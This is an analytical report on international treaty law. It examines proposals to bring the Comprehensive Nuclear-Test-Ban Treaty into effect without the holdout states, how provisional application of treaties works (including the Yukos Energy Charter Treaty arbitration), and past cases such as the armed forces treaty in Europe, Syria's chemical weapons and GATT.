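The strict conditions still determined how far the nuclear-free zone extended. Under Article 4, reproduced in the IAEA's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)*, the zone at first covered only the territory of states already bound by the treaty. It would expand to a much larger part of the western hemisphere once all the conditions were met.

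John Redick, a specialist on the treaty whom Koplow cites, argues that its early start helped to establish a regional norm and made the outsiders look at odds with their neighbours. That may have helped to bring in Argentina and Brazil, but they had also returned to civilian rule and begun inspecting each other's nuclear plants. The waiver's more certain benefit is that it let the treaty bind willing states without waiting another 34 years for Cuba.

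### The seabed agreement of 1994

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea needed ratification by any sixty countries and had met that condition by November 1993, but the United States and most other industrial countries had not joined. They objected to Part XI, which set the rules for mining the deep seabed beyond national waters. The Reagan administration had rejected Part XI's arrangements for sharing out mining sites, technology and profits. The convention had a one-year waiting period, so those rules would take effect on 16 November 1994 unless governments changed them first.

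The negotiators could not yet use the convention's amendment procedures, which would have been slow anyway. Instead they negotiated a second treaty, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), and adopted it on 28 July. They avoided the word "amendment", but the agreement prevails wherever it conflicts with Part XI.

Its drafters made it unusually easy to accept:

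- A state that had already ratified the convention could sign under a simplified procedure. The agreement would then bind it twelve months after adoption unless it objected. Sixteen states joined this way.
- Any state that ratified the convention later accepted the agreement automatically.
- From 16 November 1994, every state that had consented to the agreement's adoption would apply it provisionally unless it opted out. The record in the UN Treaty Collection's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* shows that Afghanistan, Bhutan and Ethiopia did so without ever signing. Brazil, Ireland and Sweden opted out.

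The agreement's entry condition was stricter than the convention's. Forty states had to consent, including at least seven from a group that had already invested in seabed mining, and five of those seven had to be developed countries. This ensured that some of the states able to mine the seabed and pay for the new institutions would be parties from the start. If the seven had not joined by November 1998, provisional application would have ended. The agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996 and now has 153 parties.

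Early ratifiers accepted the change because they wanted the countries that had stayed out to join. Mexico, the third state to ratify the convention, told the UN General Assembly that it was satisfied with the outcome. In 2016 eighteen states were still party to the convention but not to the agreement. In principle they could demand the original mining rules, but they have not pressed for them.

The United States, whose objections had prompted the agreement, never joined. It signed and took part provisionally for four years, but the Senate did not approve ratification.

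### A second treaty for the test ban

States that want a binding test ban could write a new treaty with the same content and an easier entry condition. But they would have to collect every ratification again, and any government could try to renegotiate other clauses it dislikes. Koplow instead proposes a short "implementing agreement" that would adopt the full text of the test-ban treaty except its entry condition, and add a waiver like the one in the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

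Each state could join by signature alone, by a signature that took effect after a year, or by signature and ratification. It would also declare whether the ban should bind it at once, after a year, or only when all Annex 2 states had ratified. The year's delay would let a cautious government see whether its rivals were joining. The ban would take effect one year after twenty states had accepted it. Every member would also have to ratify the original treaty, so each Annex 2 state that joined would bring that treaty closer to entry into force.

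Only those twenty states would have to agree, and no holdout could stop them. But the arrangement would be awkward, because the treaty's preparatory commission would have to act as a full organisation for some states and a preparatory one for the rest, with different dues for each group.

Some governments might also need fresh approval at home, which is risky. START II, a 1993 treaty between Russia and the United States on nuclear arms cuts, took so long to ratify that its deadlines became unworkable. In 1997 the two governments signed a protocol to extend them. That change had to go back to the legislatures, and neither the treaty nor the protocol ever took effect.

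The most common objection to going ahead without the holdouts is that other governments could no longer press them to ratify by arguing that they are denying everyone else a test ban. Koplow concedes this, but answers that the argument had achieved little in twenty years. He adds that holdouts could demand less in return for ratifying. The number of missing ratifications has not fallen since he wrote, which supports him.

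A more serious weakness is that the agreement would change little. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain and France have a ratification in place. Nearly all the other ratifying states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they are already barred from testing them. The agreement would add a binding test ban mainly for Britain and France, which last tested in 1991 and 1996. Members would gain the right to on-site inspections, but only on one another's territory. Koplow's case was stronger in 2017, when Russia's ratification was still in place.

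### Waiving Annex 2 together

Carlson (2019), a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, proposes a more direct route in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The ratifying states would declare, in a protocol or a resolution, that they no longer insist on every Annex 2 ratification. He argues that this would not amend the treaty, because the states would only be giving up a right of their own. If they then set up the treaty's governing bodies and acted as if it were in force, he says, the law would come to treat it as in force.

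A waiver would need the consent of all of the almost 180 ratifying states, because the treaty would then bind them all, including any that had ratified on the understanding that their rivals would be bound too. Carlson himself thinks this consensus is unlikely. Giovannini reports that Russia and members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, have rejected Carlson's proposals for bringing the treaty into force. They object that a ban without the nuclear-armed holdouts would not be comprehensive and would preserve those states' advantage. Russia's consent is no longer needed because it has revoked its ratification, but many members of the Movement have ratified, and any one of them could block a waiver.

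The negotiators could have avoided this problem in 1996 by letting each state waive the conditions for itself, as the Treaty of Tlatelolco does. They discussed this option, which would have let willing states start. The United States also proposed that, once the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had ratified, a majority of ratifying states could call a conference to consider no longer requiring the remaining listed states to ratify. Britain did not support the idea, and it would not have helped so far because the ratifications of China, Russia and the United States are all missing.

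### Applying the ban provisionally

Provisional application would give the treaty legal effect without changing its entry-into-force condition. The preparatory commission already runs the monitoring network. Applying the whole treaty provisionally would add the ban itself, on-site inspections and the governing bodies that decide on inspections. Carlson thinks that the states which adopted the treaty in the UN General Assembly in 1996 would have to agree to this, and that another Assembly resolution could record their agreement. He points to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, which governments applied provisionally for 47 years.

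That example could also worry the treaty's supporters, because an arrangement that works for 47 years gives states little reason to complete it. Koplow cites experts who feared that provisional application would let states outside the treaty delay ratification indefinitely. He also thinks a ban on testing should have the standing of a treaty fully in force.

Carlson's more modest version would apply only Article I, the ban on testing, among states that volunteered. It would need no new institutions and hardly any money. He considers it especially important that the nuclear-armed states that have ratified, now Britain and France, take part. If few other states volunteered, critics could take that as proof of weak support.

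The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010) relayed a more ambitious suggestion that the treaty, including its inspections, could take effect provisionally once all five recognised nuclear-weapon states had ratified it. That would restrain the states with the largest arsenals, but three of the five would first have to change their policy.

### The Security Council and declarations

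The UN Security Council could ban nuclear tests with a binding resolution, which would apply even to states that have never signed the treaty. At least nine of its fifteen members would have to vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members, all nuclear-weapon states, could vote against. So far, in 1998 and 2016, the Council has only "called upon" states not to test, which most lawyers read as a non-binding appeal. Even so, critics in Washington accused President Obama of using the 2016 resolution to bypass the Senate. Carlson thought a binding ban unrealistic in 2019, and it looks even less likely now that the United States and Russia have threatened to resume testing.

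A state can also bind itself, without anyone's permission, by publicly declaring that it will not test, if it makes clear that it intends a legal obligation. It could not withdraw this promise as freely as it can end a testing moratorium, which is only a policy. Britain and France could make such a declaration at any time, but the governments most likely to test again are the least likely to make one. Joint political statements are easier to obtain but are not legally binding. In 2014, 104 states, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, endorsed one that described the moratorium on testing as an international norm in practice.

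Giovannini would protect the monitoring network instead of the ban. She proposes separating the network from the treaty and running it as an independent observatory, which could adopt new technology without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. She admits this could weaken the treaty's standing and leave rich countries in control of the network.

### What the test-ban treaty lacks

The Tlatelolco waiver worked because it was in the text from the start, so no state had to consent to it later. Its first users also took little risk, because they had no nuclear weapons and each could keep its own territory free of them whatever Argentina or Brazil did. Most states that have ratified the test-ban treaty are in a similar position, but nuclear-armed states are not. The United States, for example, might fear being bound while Russia and China remained free to test.

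The seabed agreement worked because it gave better terms to the states that had stayed out, and the early ratifiers wanted those states enough to give up some of what they had won. A 1973 treaty on pollution from ships was rescued in a similar way. It needed ratification by fifteen states that together had 50 per cent of the world's merchant fleet, but after three years only three states had ratified, with less than 1 per cent. After a series of tanker accidents, governments absorbed the treaty into a 1978 protocol that postponed the rules on chemicals other than oil. The combined treaty took effect in 1983.

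The purpose of changing the test ban's entry condition would be to proceed without holdouts such as India and Egypt, and it would offer them none of the concessions they want. States also face no deadline like that of 16 November 1994 for the seabed rules. Gabriella Venturini, an international lawyer whom Koplow cites, considers it "highly unlikely" that states would attempt something so complicated for the test ban.

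Koplow's agreement still looks the most practical of the proposals that would bring the whole treaty into effect, because twenty willing states could start it without anyone else's consent. It would achieve much more if the United States, Russia and China were ready to accept the ban together and only a state such as North Korea stood in the way, because the three could then bind themselves without waiting for that state.

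## What does provisional application commit a state to?

Carlson's proposal to apply the test ban early relies on Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, which lets states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it another way. Obligations under provisional application are legally binding, but a state can usually end them at short notice by telling the other states that it does not intend to become a party.

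These obligations can be expensive. In 1994 Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, but never ratified it. Arbitrators held that the treaty had bound Russia anyway, and in 2014 they ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

### From "entry into force" to "application"

The International Law Commission's drafts called provisional application "provisional entry into force". Governments used it mostly when a matter was urgent, as with customs agreements, or when a parliament was almost certain to approve the treaty. The UN Secretariat's *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention* (2013) records how the wording changed.

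In 1965 Paul Reuter, a member of the Commission, objected that entry into force differs from application. Entry into force brings the whole treaty into effect, including its final clauses, but states using this practice only wanted to start carrying out the treaty's main rules. Roberto Ago explained that the draft covered two situations. In one, the treaty takes effect on signature and lapses if ratification does not follow. In the other, the treaty is not yet in force, and a second, smaller agreement obliges the signatories to apply the treaty's rules in the meantime. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who was drafting the articles, thought the difference purely theoretical and kept the old wording because many treaties used it.

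Governments preferred Reuter's view. At the Vienna conference in 1968, a committee of all the delegations voted 72 to 3 for "application". Some delegates then asked whether the new word had weakened the obligation. India argued that a state applying a treaty provisionally owed only the general good faith expected of signatories. Britain held that the full duty to perform treaties still applied. Yugoslavia proposed an article stating that provisionally applied treaties are binding, but the drafting committee considered this self-evident and left it out. Russia later took India's side of the argument in the Yukos case.

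Delegates also disagreed about how a state could end provisional application. In 1962 Waldock had suggested six months' notice if entry into force was "unreasonably delayed", but he withdrew this after colleagues called the phrase unclear. The Commission's text of that year let provisional application end only when the treaty entered into force or the states concerned agreed to stop. The Netherlands and Belgium objected that a government whose parliament had rejected a treaty would need the other states' permission to stop applying it. The conference therefore added a second paragraph to Article 25, which lets each state stop by its own decision. It did not accept a Polish proposal for six months' notice, or suggestions from Ceylon and India for a time limit. Provisional application can therefore end suddenly or, as with the 1947 trade agreement, last for decades.

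### How states agree to it

The Commission returned to the subject half a century later. Its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) contains twelve guidelines and fifty sample clauses. A longer version, the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021), explains the reasoning behind the guidelines. The Guide is not binding. Most of it describes existing law, and some is advice.

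A treaty can make provisional application automatic for every signatory, as the Energy Charter Treaty does, or let each state opt in, as the Arms Trade Treaty does. If the text has no such clause, states can agree to provisional application in a separate treaty. Caribbean governments did this in 2002 so that a regional climate change centre could start work before seven of them had ratified its founding agreement. States can also agree to it through a resolution of a conference or an international organisation. In 1997 the World Tourism Organization's assembly decided to provisionally apply an amendment to its statutes that too few members had approved.

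According to the International Law Commission, a resolution must reflect the agreement of the states concerned. The UN General Assembly could therefore record an agreement to apply the test ban provisionally, as Carlson suggests, but a majority vote could not impose it on states that had refused. Article 25 mentions only agreement among the "negotiating States". The Guide drops that phrase because states that took no part in the negotiations have also applied treaties provisionally. The Guide's wording seems to help a smaller group of volunteers, since it requires agreement only among the states that will apply the treaty.

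A single state can also offer to apply a treaty provisionally by declaration, but the Guide requires the other states to accept the offer expressly. Practice has been looser. Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, although the convention had no clause allowing this, and the other parties simply did not object.

States may provisionally apply only part of a treaty. Agreements with trade provisions often work this way, and so do agreements that the European Union and its members sign together, because the Union and its members have power over different subjects. Provisional application can continue after the treaty enters into force for states that have not yet ratified it.

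### What binds them

Under Guideline 6, provisional application "produces a legally binding obligation to apply the treaty" unless the states agree on a weaker effect. States must perform that obligation in good faith. A state that breaches it is internationally responsible, as it would be for breaching any other treaty obligation, and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse.

The Commission adds that provisional application is not identical to entry into force, because some rules of treaty law do not apply to it. In *Kardassopoulos v. Georgia*, a 2007 decision on the Energy Charter Treaty, a different group of arbitrators held that a signatory must apply the treaty "as if" it had already entered into force. The two statements are compatible because a state applying a treaty provisionally must do what a party would do, but is freer than a party to stop.

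The Guide leaves open whether a state may make reservations limited to the period of provisional application, because the Commission found too little practice to set a rule. A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the effect of a provision for itself. A state's declaration that it will not apply the treaty provisionally at all is not a reservation.

### How much easier is it to leave?

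Article 25 sets no notice period for ending provisional application. The Commission considered applying the rule for withdrawal from treaties in force but decided against it, partly to keep provisional application flexible. It accepts that termination may take effect as soon as the other states receive the notice, although it recommends longer notice where a treaty sets up institutions. The table compares the notice required in three cases.

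| | To end provisional application | To withdraw once the treaty is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, if the treaty has no rule of its own | No minimum | At least 12 months, and only where a right to withdraw can be implied |
| 1995 agreement on high-seas fish stocks | On written notice | One year |
| Energy Charter Treaty | 60 days | One year, and not in a member's first five years |

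A state that ends provisional application under Article 25 does not have to explain why. By contrast, the Prohibition Treaty requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal and the Non-Proliferation Treaty three, and both require the state to explain what extraordinary events led to its decision.

The state must, however, announce that it will not join the treaty, which may be politically awkward for a government that only wants a pause. The Guide therefore allows other grounds for leaving. A state could end provisional application while still planning to ratify the treaty. It could also suspend the treaty only towards a state that had committed a serious breach, and resume once the breach had been put right.

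Ending provisional application does not normally cancel obligations that have already arisen. The Energy Charter Treaty goes further by requiring a state that ends provisional application to keep protecting existing investments for another twenty years, unless it is on a list of exempted signatories. Russia, which was not on the list, gave sixty days' notice on 20 August 2009, and its provisional application ended on 19 October. It has no obligation to protect investments made after that date, but it must protect earlier ones until 19 October 2029.

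### Yukos and the limits of a signature

Between 2003 and 2006, Russian authorities drove Yukos, then the country's largest oil company, into bankruptcy with huge demands for allegedly unpaid taxes, according to *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025) by the Warsaw research centre OSW. Former shareholders say the Kremlin wanted to silence the company's chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a critic of President Putin. Three companies that had owned shares, Yukos Universal, Hulley Enterprises and Veteran Petroleum, brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty. Transnational Dispute Management's *Yukos Universal Limited (Isle of Man) v The Russian Federation* summarises the case.

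Article 26 of the treaty lets a foreign investor take a government to international arbitration. Russia had not ratified the treaty, so the arbitrators could hear the claims only if Article 26 applied provisionally. In an interim award of 30 November 2009, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, they decided that it did. The better-known award of July 2014 dealt with Russia's conduct and set the damages.

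The outcome of the dispute depended on Article 45, which obliges every signatory to apply the treaty provisionally, with two exceptions. Paragraph 1, the limitation clause, requires this only "to the extent that such provisional application is not inconsistent" with the signatory's constitution, laws or regulations. Paragraph 2 lets a state declare, when it signs, that it cannot accept provisional application, but then neither the state nor its investors can claim the benefits of provisional application. Twelve states made this declaration, among them Australia, Japan, Norway and Switzerland, but Russia did not.

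The investors argued that Russia should have announced any legal difficulty when it signed. The arbitrators disagreed, because nothing in paragraph 1 requires a declaration. Russia could wait until the arbitration to rely on its own law, even though it had strongly supported provisional application for years. The arbitrators then had to decide what the limitation clause meant.

Russia argued that each article of the treaty should be compared with domestic law and only those that conflicted should be dropped. The phrase "to the extent that" normally expresses degree, and drafters who wanted an all-or-nothing rule could have written "if". Russia also pointed out that a regulation was unlikely to forbid provisional application of a whole treaty, so the word "regulations" made more sense in an article-by-article comparison. On this reading, Article 26 did not apply because Russian law did not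 allow arbitrators to decide disputes about taxation or expropriation without parliament's approval.

The investors answered that the clause asked only whether a signatory's law permitted provisional application at all. If it did, the whole treaty applied. The arbitrators agreed, for three main reasons:

- The word "such" refers back to the provisional application of "this Treaty", which they took to mean the entire treaty.
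- Six states, including Austria, Italy and Turkey, had relied on the limitation clause, and each had used it to refuse the whole treaty.
- If a state could select articles, it could make new claims about its own law once a dispute had begun, and other governments would never know what it had accepted.

Russian law plainly allowed provisional application, and an expert witness counted about 45 treaties that Russia was applying provisionally. The arbitrators looked at the law as it stood when Russia signed, so that no state could escape its obligations by changing its law afterwards. They also applied Russia's method to Article 26 and reached the same result.

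Russia's reading fits the words better. The arbitrators accepted that "to the extent that" often has the meaning Russia gave it, and their own interpretation makes it mean little more than "if". In 1994 the European Union and its members had also recorded that the clause created no commitment beyond what a signatory's existing legal order allowed. The arbitrators explained this as a statement about the Union's limited powers. The arbitrators' best argument was the practical one that a promise is of little use if the other side cannot find out what it covers.

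### The awards in the Dutch courts

The arbitration took place in The Hague, so Russia could ask Dutch courts to set the awards aside. The district court set them aside in April 2016. Transnational Dispute Management reports that the court read the limitation clause as Russia did and examined the arbitration article, Article 26, separately. The court found that Russian law required parliament's approval before arbitrators could judge public acts such as tax measures (The Hague District Court, 2016). Parliament had never ratified the treaty, so the court concluded that Article 26 did not apply and the arbitrators had no power to hear the case.

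The Hague Court of Appeal reversed this judgment in February 2020. According to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Revival of the Yukos Awards Against Russia* (2020), the judges stressed that the treaty was meant to give investors stable conditions and that signatories had accepted this from the moment they signed. They found that applying Article 26 provisionally did not violate Russia's constitution, laws or regulations.

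In November 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's complaints about how the lower court had interpreted the treaty, which made that part of the lower court's judgment final (Dutch Supreme Court, *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*, 2021). Russia had also alleged fraud in the arbitration, but the lower court had dismissed the allegation on procedural grounds. The Supreme Court sent that question to a court in Amsterdam (De Brauw, *Supreme Court confirms Tribunal's jurisdiction in Yukos case*, 2021), which rejected the allegation in 2024. On 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal, bringing what it called "a definitive end" to the legal battle over the award (AP, 2025). With interest, Russia now owes more than $65 billion, according to OSW.

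Investors still have to go to courts in other countries to collect the money. Rogers, Beale and colleagues (2025) report in *The Yukos Saga Continues* that the English Court of Appeal refused to let Russia claim immunity against enforcement.

The Dutch rulings settle that Article 26 bound Russia, but arbitrators in other cases do not have to adopt the all-or-nothing reading. A government that uses the same wording in a new treaty could face the same argument.

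### Can a government bind a country without its parliament?

Provisional application can begin as soon as a government signs, whereas ratification often requires a vote in parliament. Critics object that this lets ministers commit a country before its legislators have decided. Guatemala, Costa Rica, Cameroon and Uruguay told the Vienna conference that they could not support Article 25 because it conflicted with their constitutions. Greece warned of clashes between international and constitutional law.

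Waldock was surprised by the concern, because no state has to agree to provisional application. Several delegations advised states with constitutional difficulties not to conclude treaties that provided for it. The freedom to refuse protects a parliament only if its own government respects the constitution. Under Guideline 11, a government's consent remains valid even if it broke domestic law, unless the violation was obvious to other states and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A parliament that objects afterwards can press the government to give notice to end provisional application, but it can't undo obligations that have already arisen.

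The Yukos case supports the critics to some extent. Russia's parliament never approved the treaty, yet the treaty's protection of existing investors will have lasted almost 35 years by the time it ends in 2029. But the arbitrators found that Russian treaty law lets the authority that signs a treaty decide whether to apply it provisionally. When the government submitted the treaty for ratification, it also told parliament that provisional application had been consistent with Russian law at the time of signing. So the executive was using a power that Russian law recognised, though parliament may not have expected such large consequences.

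States have found several ways to protect their parliaments' role. An opt-out, such as paragraph 2 of Article 45, gives other governments the most certainty because they can see who has refused, but it lowers participation. An opt-in is equally clear and needs no action from a government that wants to wait for its parliament, but fewer states may use it.

Limitation clauses let governments sign without first checking every provision against domestic law. The Energy Charter Treaty included one because its negotiators wanted as many signatories as possible to apply the treaty from the start. But the clause also left other signatories unsure how far a state was applying the treaty. Luxembourg and Turkey, for example, relied on it without submitting any declaration. A state that uses the formal opt-out gives up the benefits of provisional application, but the limitation clause doesn't require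 this, so a state that doesn't disclose its legal difficulties may keep benefits that a more open state loses.

Drafters can reduce this uncertainty with clearer wording. Several trade agreements of the European Free Trade Association allow provisional application only "if" a state's constitutional requirements permit it, which more clearly suggests an all-or-nothing test. The West African energy protocol of 2003 repeats the Energy Charter Treaty's limitation clause almost exactly, so it has the same ambiguity.

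A 2004 agreement between the United States and the Marshall Islands on intercepting weapons shipments at sea provides a better safeguard by requiring each government to notify the other immediately of any limits on provisional application, and of any change to those limits. The Energy Charter Treaty's secretariat encouraged signatories to disclose such limits in the 1990s, but the treaty did not require disclosure, so the arbitrators could not hold Russia's silence against it.

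## Where has provisional application been used, and did it work?

States differ widely in how often they agree to apply treaties provisionally. Gómez-Robledo (2016), who led the International Law Commission's work on the subject, reported in *Fourth report on the provisional application of treaties* that only three of the 468 treaties Serbia signed in four years allowed for it. In West Africa, the Commission found that 48 of a collection of 59 treaties from the regional economic community allowed for provisional application. Most treaties applied this way are bilateral, but governments have also provisionally applied several large arms treaties and the main postwar trade agreement.

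### Europe's armed forces treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed on 19 November 1990, limited the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and Warsaw Pact countries could keep in Europe. It could not enter into force until ten days after all of these countries had deposited their ratifications. The Soviet Union then broke up, which raised the number of countries that had to ratify to 29.

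The *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990) put parts of the treaty into effect from the day of signature. These parts covered information exchange, a joint consultative group and preparations for inspections, but not the weapons limits or the inspections themselves. The protocol was to last twelve months. According to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1992), governments extended it by three months and then by five, which took it to about 19 July 1992.

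In mid-June 1992 eleven states had not completed ratification, and Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan could not do so before a summit in Helsinki on 9 and 10 July. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Last Crisis* recounts how an American ambassador, Lynn Hansen, proposed applying the whole treaty provisionally. US government lawyers "rejected it totally", he recalled, but the president and key senators approved, and negotiators persuaded the other governments within ten days.

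All 29 states signed the *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992) on 10 July. It applied the whole treaty for 120 days from 17 July, or until the treaty entered into force if that came sooner. Deadlines that the treaty counted from its entry into force would also run from 17 July. The states adopted it at an extraordinary conference, which they could call because the 1990 protocol had already put the treaty's clause on such conferences into effect. Supporters of the test-ban treaty cannot use its amendment clause in the same way.

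Canadian inspectors arrived in Russia on the first day. NATO countries had planned 251 inspections in the east during the 120 days, 45 of them American, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Britain expected to make about 30 inspections and receive about 30, according to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament. In December a minister reported in Hansard that Britain had made 21 inspections in former Warsaw Pact countries and received seven from them.

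The treaty entered into force on 9 November 1992, and its three-year reduction phase began five days later. By November 1994 the parties had carried out more than 70 per cent of the required reductions, against a target of 60 per cent, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. These reductions covered about 35,000 major weapons. Provisional application probably saved almost four months, and it may have kept the treaty from losing momentum while Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan ratified. It could not secure the treaty permanently, and in 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend its obligations.

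### Syria's thirty days

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, just over three weeks after a chemical attack at Ghouta, near Damascus. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that it did so under Russian and American pressure, to avert air strikes. The convention would normally have bound Syria from 14 October, but Syria applied it provisionally in the meantime.

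On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision, OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), which states that provisional application "gives immediate effect" to the convention's provisions for Syria. It set these deadlines:

- 1 October 2013: inspections begin.
- 4 October: Syria supplies further details of its chemicals, munitions and sites.
- 27 October: Syria submits its formal declaration, and inspectors finish visiting every site it has listed.
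- 1 November: Syria destroys its equipment for producing chemical weapons and filling munitions.
- First half of 2014: Syria completes the elimination of all its chemical weapons material and equipment.

Only the first two deadlines fell before the convention fully bound Syria. The declaration followed on 24 October, according to B2's *First step in Syria's plan to dismantle chemical weapons* (2013). Other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

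But the declaration was incomplete. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have raised 26 issues about it since 2014 and resolved only seven. Besides the 26 declared locations, more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, after Syria ignored a demand to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017.

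Inspectors made better progress after the Assad government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July. In August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

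Syria was fully bound by the convention when it filed its declaration, so provisional application does not explain the hidden weapons. It also contributed only a little to the early progress. It let inspectors start about two weeks sooner, but the threat of force better explains Syria's cooperation, and the UN Security Council adopted a resolution on 27 September that required Syria to comply with the OPCW's decision. The Executive Council recorded that the decision set no precedent.

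### Open Skies and New START

The Open Skies Treaty of March 1992 lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. To enter into force, it needed twenty ratifications, including those of every state obliged to accept at least eight flights a year. Russia and the other states in that group could each block the treaty, and it did not enter into force until 1 January 2002.

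Signatories provisionally applied a few provisions in the meantime, at first for twelve months and then through repeated extensions. The most important provision set up a consultative commission in Vienna, which settled technical questions such as how to share the cost of flights and how to set minimum heights for cameras. Governments also arranged trial flights with one another, but no state could demand an observation flight under the treaty for almost ten years. The preparation was useful once those flights began, but it did not make them start sooner, because Russia and Belarus did not deposit their ratifications until November 2001.

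Some provisions of New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also applied from signature, but the limits on weapons, the full exchange of data and the inspections did not. Inspections under the previous treaty had ended when it expired in December 2009, so neither country could inspect the other's nuclear bases again until April 2011, two months after New START entered into force.

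### Bans that volunteers can start early

Three treaties on conventional weapons let each state choose whether to apply some provisions provisionally. As Gómez-Robledo notes, a state joining the Mine Ban Convention or the Cluster Munitions Convention may declare that it will apply the core prohibitions before the treaty enters into force for that state. The Arms Trade Treaty allows the same for its rules on prohibited arms transfers and export risk assessments.

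Under the first two conventions, a state can make the declaration only when it deposits its ratification, so the declaration covers only the wait before the treaty takes effect for that state. That wait is five to six months for a state joining the Mine Ban Convention today. By the time a state ratifies, its government has already decided to give up the weapons and its parliament has usually approved the treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty also allows declarations at signature, so a government can bind itself before its parliament votes. It can often apply the rules covered by the declaration through its existing export licensing system.

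The Mine Ban Convention's provisional application clause covers only the first paragraph of Article 1, which bans using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines. It omits the duty to destroy existing mines, which is in the next paragraph. A state that opts in therefore stops using and buying mines at once but can wait to destroy its stocks.

These clauses probably change behaviour less than provisional application of the armed forces treaty did. A state that volunteers to apply a ban provisionally has usually accepted it already, and its declaration does not restrain a rival that stays outside the treaty.

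### The tariff agreement that stayed provisional

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 was meant to be temporary. Governments were also negotiating a charter for an International Trade Organization, which was to take over the agreement. Eight of them, including the United States, Britain and France, began to apply the agreement provisionally on 1 January 1948. The American government stopped seeking Congress's approval of the charter in 1950, and the organisation never came into being. The tariff agreement continued, and the charter's interim commission provided its staff.

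Governments applied the tariff cuts and the rule of equal treatment among members in full, but applied many of the other rules only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". This exemption let the American president take part without asking Congress to change the law. For example, the United States could keep an older law that put extra duties on subsidised imports without proof that the imports had harmed American producers, although the agreement required such proof. The exemption resembles the limitation clause in the Energy Charter Treaty, but it covered only existing laws and, as members later agreed, only those that left the government no choice.

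To enter into force definitively, the agreement needed acceptance by countries with 85 per cent of the signatories' trade, but hardly any countries accepted it. In 1955 members agreed that a government could keep its exemption after definitive acceptance, but this made little difference. The provisional arrangement worked well enough that governments had no pressing reason to replace it.

By most measures, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was a success. It grew from 23 original signatories to 128 members, and successive rounds of negotiation greatly reduced tariffs on manufactured goods. Its weakness was that some countries could keep old protectionist laws for decades while others followed the rules in full. The World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, ended this exemption except for certain shipping laws.

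### What starts early and what waits

| Case | Applied early | Left for later | Length of early application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff agreement | Tariff cuts and equal treatment; other rules where existing law allowed | Changing conflicting laws | 47 years |
| Armed forces treaty, in part | Information exchange, consultative group, inspection preparations | Limits, inspections, destruction | 20 months |
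| Armed forces treaty, in full | The whole treaty, including inspections | The reduction phase, which began after entry into force | 115 days |
| Open Skies Treaty | Consultative commission and preparations | Observation flights | Almost ten years |
| New START | Provisions listed in its protocol | Limits, full data exchange, inspections | Ten months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention in Syria | The whole convention, including inspections | Most of the destruction | 30 days |
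| Mine Ban and Cluster Munitions Conventions | Core prohibitions | Destroying stocks, clearing land | Usually months |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Forbidden transfers and export assessments | Reporting and other duties | Until the treaty binds the state |

States usually start with obligations they can reverse. If a treaty fails, a government can leave a commission or start buying mines again, but it cannot recover tanks it has destroyed or take back what foreign inspectors have learned. Prohibitions and meetings also cost little and often need no new laws.

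Unfortunately, the obligations postponed until a treaty enters into force are often the ones that reassure a rival, since a promise not to build a weapon is less reassuring when nobody can check it. Inspections under the armed forces treaty began, unusually, before every state had ratified. But by then the states that had ratified held more than 90 per cent of the weapons it limited, and the other three had promised to ratify soon. In the Syrian case, only Syria was inspected, and it was under threat of attack. Neither case suggests that rivals would readily accept inspections while ratification was still in doubt.

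### Does an early start delay ratification?

The tariff agreement and some agreements on trade in commodities support the fear, raised about the test ban, that provisional application lets states put off ratifying. The International Law Commission found that some commodity agreements never entered into force, but governments kept applying them provisionally, even past their original end date. The Commission warns that provisional application is no substitute for entry into force.

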